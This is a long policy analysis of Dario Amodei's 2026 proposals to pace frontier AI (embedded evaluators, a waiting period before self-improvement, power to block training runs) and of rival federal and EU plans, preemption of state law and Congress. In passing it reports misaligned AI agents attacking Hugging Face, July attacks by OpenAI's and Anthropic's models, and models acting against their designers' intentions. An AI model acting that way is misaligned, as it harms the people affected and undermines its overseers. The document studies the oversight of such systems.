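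By September, Amodei had decided that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do if it were more capable. He said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. He thinks even an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

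Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company, much the same access as its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The first step most directly answers the objection to testing at release, because embedded evaluators would examine training as well as finished models.

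On 30 November Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the wording for Newsweek:

- **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess a new frontier model each time it began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The government could block commercial releases and also "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk.
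- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** The law would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The table compares the three sets of proposals by the stage at which each would apply.

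| Stage | June essay and framework | September essay | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Security duties only | Embedded evaluators examine the process | Risk assessment; government can block |
| Internal use starts | Next risk report, if the model is substantially riskier | Embedded evaluators check safety practices and report incidents | New risk assessment; government can block |
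| Model helps build its successor | Tests for automated research | Agreed limits on unchecked progress | Waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Release | Tests, system card, possible block | Time for evaluators to confirm safeguards | Outside tests; government can block |
| Who complies | Covered developers, by law | Anthropic by choice, others if governments require it | All frontier developers, by law |

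The November power is also broader in the risks it covers. In June, Amodei limited the power to block to four named risks, but the new tests would cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control "as well as other key national security risks". That phrase could cover almost anything, and the Commerce Department had already used a national security power to shut down two of his company's models. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A good process would help, but Congress should keep a closed list of risks because it gives a court a clearer limit to enforce.

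A government that wanted to block a training run would also have to act before there was a model to test. It could inspect the developer's security, monitoring and record with the previous model, and ask for a forecast of the new model's abilities. Weak security would be a sound reason to delay a run, because inspectors can test it beforehand. A forecast of dangerous abilities is less reliable evidence, and an official who relied on one would have wide discretion. Whether to allow internal use is easier to judge, because by then evaluators can test the model itself.

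### A waiting period for new models

The speed limit is the most novel of the five principles. Its main proposal, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), is a waiting period before developers could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let an agency extend it substantially.

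Usefully, the wait sets a company back more as the danger rises. Suppose a new model would make a company's researchers 10% faster than the old one did. During a 75-day wait, the company would lose the equivalent of 7.5 days of work at the old pace. If the new model would double their speed, it would lose 75 days. The rule would hardly affect ordinary improvements, but would slow a company considerably once AI was doing most of the research.

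A 90-day period would also give outsiders time to conduct a review. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 77 days. The biosecurity group SecureBio spent two months on a trial review of one section of an earlier risk report, during which Anthropic reportedly answered more than 70 follow-up questions.

But if the 2028 model finished training on 3 April and the wait began that day, the developer could not use it for capability research until some time between 2 June and 2 July. If the company released the model on 15 May as planned, its customers, who might include rival AI companies, would have it before the company's own researchers could use it. Amodei's wording seems to apply the ban to everyone, but a developer can't easily tell whether a customer is improving a frontier model or fixing ordinary software. Congress could apply the ban to all covered developers, whose embedded evaluators could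 check compliance, or postpone the release until the wait was over.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has modelled how much time such rules would gain. In its median result, a wait of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are very uncertain, and they depend on a model of how AI speeds up research, which specialists disagree about even for the present. If they are roughly right, the proposed wait would slow progress but come nowhere near stopping it.

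### What Anthropic has done without a law

Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards these principles. The oldest is embedded evaluation, which began with six METR employees in October. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic gave them company hardware, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its risk team, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. The six work under an enforceable contract and are walled off from the rest of METR. Anthropic normally doesn't share its models' architecture with them because, it says, evaluators also work with competitors and the architecture seldom matters for judging risk.

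Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but it still makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. Readers who see that a passage is missing must therefore trust either Anthropic or METR about what it contained.

The arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is less independent. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the firm while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team working inside Anthropic has a clear reason to keep the client happy.

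The waiting period is newer and much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Lotz describes it as an experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that "advances the frontier", waits 14 days before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. METR's brief look at Mythos 5.1 before its release lasted about as long. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

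Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees away from frontier work, including to alignment projects. Lifland's model estimates the effect of the six-week delay at only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime and the later run can use its discoveries. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay may still be worthwhile if the new model has better security from the start.

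Anthropic has paused general releases of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause shows the weakness of a law that applies at release, because the company could keep using a new model for its own work without being subject to the law.

### What outsiders can check

The public can confirm very little of this. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a pretraining run and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

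The embedded METR team could do better than either guess. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so people with access to internal systems should notice if one starts early. To confirm a delay, they would also need to see plans made before the decision that show Anthropic had intended to begin in November. The 14-day wait is harder to verify. Evaluators would have to review records of how staff used the new model and decide which tasks counted as capability research, and much of the code researchers write serves both capability and safety work.

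Amodei expects voluntary steps to spread, because job candidates who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down why. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's standard is "still woefully inadequate", and that leading the race in order to set an example also makes everyone race faster. Amodei largely agrees with his critics about self-regulation. He wrote in November that nobody should trust it as a complete solution, since one company that defects is enough to put the public at risk.

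### The case against going further

A rule on training would be more disruptive than a test at release. A release test delays sales of a finished product, while blocking a training run can leave expensive chips idle and delay everything that depends on the new model, including medicines and better defensive software. It would also give Chinese developers more time to catch up. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

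Lifland objects from the opposite side. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. If he is right, none of the five principles is nearly enough. Neither man can yet show how long alignment will take, but Lifland assumes it will take many years, and Amodei assumes that a year or two would make a large difference.

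Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. An agency that can stop a training run has to know about it in advance, so officials and evaluators would hold some of the industry's most valuable commercial information. Spies could target any of them. The public would see less of the evidence than it does for a released model, which anyone can try. A decision to block a run would probably rest on the kind of internal evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, given the state of the science, but would rather the government make them than companies assessing themselves.

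Companies that agreed to slow down together without a law could also break antitrust law. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. A company can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic says it has, but if the leading developers agreed to delay their next models by six weeks, they would be taking a real legal risk. A statute that set the limit itself would largely remove that risk,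 which is a reason to prefer the legislation Amodei wants over private agreements.

Any limit on the whole industry also needs a quantity that inspectors can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested pretraining loss. As Kaplan (2026) describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response.

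Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it, the loss over N tokens is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ. Perplexity, eᴸ, is easier to interpret. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.8 gives a perplexity of about 6.

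Evaluators could read the loss during training, before the model is ready for any task, rather than waiting for release. But Kaplan also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and reward. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning, which would make the model more dangerous without changing the loss. The loss also depends on which text the model has to predict, so an agency would need to test every company's model on the same hidden sample.

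Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, while Amodei leans toward blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Regulators could enforce a cap without judging how dangerous a model is, which makes the cap easier to defend in court. But inspectors would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, which often runs on the same chips, and notice when better methods let a company do more research within the same cap.

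## Rival plans, state law and the prospects in Congress

Amodei's sixth premise is that legislators can pass the law in time. By early December 2026, six months after his essay, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The main plans all call for the largest developers to disclose their safety practices and let outsiders check them. They differ on whether anyone should be able to stop a release and what should happen to existing state laws.

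### Who could stop a release

OpenAI's June blueprint would give nobody that power. CAISI would test models before release but could only recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI says it wants to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper". Khan thinks this could work for most harms but not for catastrophes, because a published warning doesn't prevent a release and a later lawsuit doesn't undo the damage. Khan also suggests giving CAISI a limited extension if it misses its deadline, whereas OpenAI would let the developer go ahead.

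OpenAI's choice of CAISI also differs from Trump's June order, which put the NSA in charge of evaluation, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out. A civilian agency could probably publish more of its work, but it would need classified information from the security agencies to test for the worst attacks.

Google has also published a blueprint. The advocacy group ARI objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no plan, including those from the three leading developers, requires a company's safety practices to be adequate. This is a fair criticism of the June framework's basic duties, since each developer would write its own standards. It is slightly unfair to the framework as a whole, because the optional remedies include fines for releasing models with "inadequately mitigated risks".

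On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require licensed private auditors to examine the leading developers twice a year. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but finds a gap in its enforcement. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, but CAISI would have clear authority to penalise only failures such as not hiring an auditor or withholding records. A company could therefore cooperate with its auditor and then ignore the advice.

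The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and the authority to license auditors and write rules for them. That funding is about five times the $19 million that outside reviews of eight developers might cost.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as based on the earlier draft. Its duties increase with the size of the developer. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June.

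The bill would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The reckless developer in the earlier example, which kept a dangerous model on sale for 64 days, could be fined up to $64 million for a single continuing violation. That is far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but small if a prompt release is worth $2 billion.

ARI's August plan has the strictest default. Besides the 72-hour emergency orders, it would require every developer's safety framework to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the developer and the government disagreed whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would stop until they settled the dispute. In the earlier example, the law allows a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, and the model's risk lies somewhere between 0.2% and 3%. ARI's rule would keep that model off the market because of the uncertainty,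 much as prior approval would.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine developers that refuse. The duties for developers of these models began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

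The EU is less strict about outside testing than this power suggests. CSIS notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluations, which were as controversial in Europe as in the American states. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for independent evaluators. It makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. With so few evaluators available, developers might use the second exception often.

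| Plan | Who examines the models | Who can stop one | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | Developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Displaced narrowly, and only by a strong federal law |
| OpenAI | CAISI before release, plus yearly private audits | Nobody | Displaced for the same frontier risks |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private auditors, twice a year | No clear power | Laws on AI development frozen for three years |
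| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent auditors | Commerce Secretary, in emergencies | Uniform national standards |
| ARI | Government examiners first, private ones later | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Displaced only where the federal rule protects at least as well |
| EU AI Act | Developer, with outside evaluators under the code | European Commission | One set of rules for all member states |

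### How many companies, and which risks?

ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or started to, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its compute threshold is ten times Anthropic's, but its spending threshold is much lower. The two plans would therefore cover different companies:

- A startup that spends $150 million on a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and little on anything else, falls under ARI's plan but not Anthropic's.
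- A company with $20 billion in AI revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls under Anthropic's plan but not ARI's.

ARI's compute threshold is better at catching a small laboratory with a very large model. But because it is the same as California's, it could miss some leading developers, including Anthropic. ARI wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of capability.

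ARI's list of risks is also longer, adding chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence campaigns by foreign states. Regulators could add risks to the list but not remove them. The weapons are easy to justify, and SB 53 already covers most of them. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation, but manipulation is harder to justify as a reason for blocking a model, because an official could apply the term to a chatbot's answers about an election. Congress could require developers to test for manipulation and publish the results, but not let an agency block a release because of them.

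ARI asks for much more than Anthropic does on automated research. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research AI performs, measured partly by the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, and on what share of the AI's output a human checks. If automation changed materially between reports, they would have four business days to tell the government. At the pace METR measured in November, models' time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly reports, compared with 3.2 between six-monthly ones. ARI's plan would also bar penalties based solely on a truthful disclosure, which would reduce the incentive to understate a danger.

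The whole ARI regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The deadline would force legislators to reconsider rules they wrote for much weaker models. But a law can also lapse because Congress is deadlocked over something else, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did for six weeks during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. A similar lapse in 2036 could suspend the testing of models far more capable than today's.

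### What would happen to state law?

Federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can displace state law on a single point or across a whole subject. If its intent is unclear, the courts decide what it meant.

Anthropic says Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the June framework. Even then, federal law would override only state rules on the functions Congress expressly takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, evaluator licensing and closely related reporting. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour.

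This condition is harder to meet than Anthropic's advice on enforcement suggests. The strongest measures presumably include the power to block a model, but Anthropic also says that policymakers could begin with something lighter. If Congress began with the lighter version, the laws in California, New York and Illinois would have to stay in force. This is consistent, but people who want to get rid of state laws would have little reason to support the lighter version.

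Anthropic's condition could also weaken some existing protections. A federal law that copied the June framework would satisfy the condition and could replace New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents with a 15-day one. Congress should adopt ARI's rule, which would prevent this. It lets a company satisfy a state requirement by obeying federal law only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. A 15-day deadline is less protective than a 72-hour one, so the state deadlines would stay in force.

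Both organisations also want companies to remain liable under state law even if they comply with the federal rules. Two Supreme Court rulings on medical regulation show why Congress needs to say so explicitly. In 2008, the Court ruled that the FDA's full premarket approval of a medical device generally barred patients from suing under state law over the device's safety. A year later, it let a patient sue over the warnings on a drug's label, although the FDA had approved the label. Congress had expressly preempted state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs.

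If a model passed a federal test and an attacker then used it to help shut down a hospital, the hospital could still sue the developer for negligence under Anthropic's rule. The developer could present the test result as evidence that it had been careful, but the result would not end the case. If compliance gave the developer immunity, it would have less reason to fix a problem the evaluator had missed.

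### The case for one national rule

The Trump administration wants much broader preemption. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and so wants to bar states from regulating it. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) published an argument that the administration needs Congress to act, because a lawsuit can challenge only one state law at a time.

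OpenAI accepts state laws as a first stage toward a national standard. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states work out common rules and the federal government builds them into a national standard. Under OpenAI's blueprint, that standard would then displace state laws on the same risks to give companies certainty.

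Having several state disclosure laws seems to have added little work for developers so far. Bullock finds that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. A developer can write one safety framework for all three and use the shortest reporting deadline everywhere.

The argument for a national rule is much stronger when it comes to blocking models. If a government is to have the power to stop a release, a single federal decision makes more sense than separate state ones. Suppose ten states each review every new model, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. If their errors were independent, only about 35% of safe models (0.9¹⁰) would pass all ten reviews. A developer could withhold a model only from the states that objected, but that would be awkward for customers with offices across the country.

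Bullock's own argument for a federal law is about expertise. Illinois will require audits, but its statute doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to write detailed rules for them, and the companies will pay their own auditors. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards and revoke an auditor's licence. In California, xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a very brief framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. These are good reasons for federal rules, but Congress can create them without abolishing the state ones.

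The draft Great American AI Act would, for three years, preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes choosing what to train a model to do, so a court might find that a state ban on training chatbots to make children emotionally dependent on them regulates development, even though the ban has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock would accept federal rules on catastrophic risk replacing state rules on the same subject, but he thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good because a court would probably read it to preempt more than that.

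House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

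Khan warns of a gap if Congress cancels state laws before the federal replacement is operating. Suppose the draft had become law on 1 January 2027 and CAISI needed two years to write its rules and license auditors. Illinois's first yearly audit, due in 2028, would not happen, and no federal audit would replace it until 2029. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until the federal one is operating.

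### Congress after the election

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. The FRONTIER Act expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says she is preparing a stronger version. It would put independent evaluators inside the largest developers and require companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order specific corrections, or pause a model, if its developer failed to deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

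The June framework might not have covered the July attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but a duty to report near misses probably would have. The attack on Hugging Face had already influenced the debate. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that by August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill and have a committee take it up in September.

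Trahan's article appeared on 1 December, the day after Amodei published his five principles, and their plans overlap on embedded evaluators and the power to pause a model. She attributes her changes to months of feedback, so the overlap suggests that he was asking for things an influential Democrat already supported, not that his appeal persuaded her. Other readers of the November essay, such as Mowshowitz and Lifland, wanted him to go further.

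Other Democrats have different priorities. Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, named protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres as a priority, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles AI legislation, published six principles covering catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

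Trahan sees the election as a mandate for rules on AI. She notes that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one. But people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill without having a view on testing AI models for biological weapons risks. A Reuters poll in October is better evidence. Most voters polled wanted new AI regulations and thought Washington was not taking the risks seriously enough.

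### Getting past a veto

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate before they can reach the president. Overriding his veto would then take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even a comfortable Democratic majority would need many Republicans to override him.

Some Republicans support binding rules. Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Scott Franklin of Florida was among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote shows little support for barring state AI laws without a federal replacement, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of senators would let an agency block a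 model.

Democrats could attach the rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Trump would then have to reject the whole bill to block the rules, and Congress overrode him when he vetoed the annual defence bill at the end of his first term. But the tactic is far from certain to work, since the White House tried and failed to add its own ban on state AI laws to a defence bill.

The administration needs Congress to displace state laws, so it might also accept mandatory tests in exchange for a single national standard. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the threat of a veto could push legislators towards light rules that address the main concerns. Such a compromise would probably look more like OpenAI's plan than Amodei's, with official tests but no power to block models. It would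 then be too weak to meet Anthropic's condition for displacing state law.

The administration's views may also change. According to CSIS, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, of releasing powerful models only "after they've been proven safe". In June the government forced two models off the market. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation was much more likely than people expected.

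### Could a law arrive in time?

American states have acted faster than the EU, which is a practical argument for leaving them free to act. The EU began adapting its AI Act to general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the Commission could not enforce the resulting duties until August 2026, more than three and a half years later. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about 15 months after Governor Newsom vetoed the earlier bill.

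If Congress passed Amodei's law in June 2027, which would be quick, and Trump signed it, the first reviews might begin in December 2027, because the June 2026 framework would give developers six months to hire evaluators. If the trend METR measured in November 2026 continued until then, the length of tasks the best public models could complete would have grown about 12-fold, from 27 hours to more than 300, or about eight working weeks. If the law had to wait for the next president, who takes office on 20 January 2029, the first reviews could hardly begin before the middle of that year.

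Passing a law would also leave much of the detail unsettled. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Defining reportable AI incidents in the statute, as Anthropic proposes, would save some of that time. The agency would still have to decide who counts as a qualified evaluator and how much risk is "significant".

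Amodei's sixth premise is therefore doubtful for models released in 2027, and it has already failed for the cyber risk, which he considered present in June 2026. A later law could still cover more dangerous models, including any that give substantial help with biological weapons. Meanwhile, the new majorities can use powers that don't need the president's signature. In October, committee leaders asked five AI companies to describe their security and report any cases of their models acting against their designers' intentions. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the answers.
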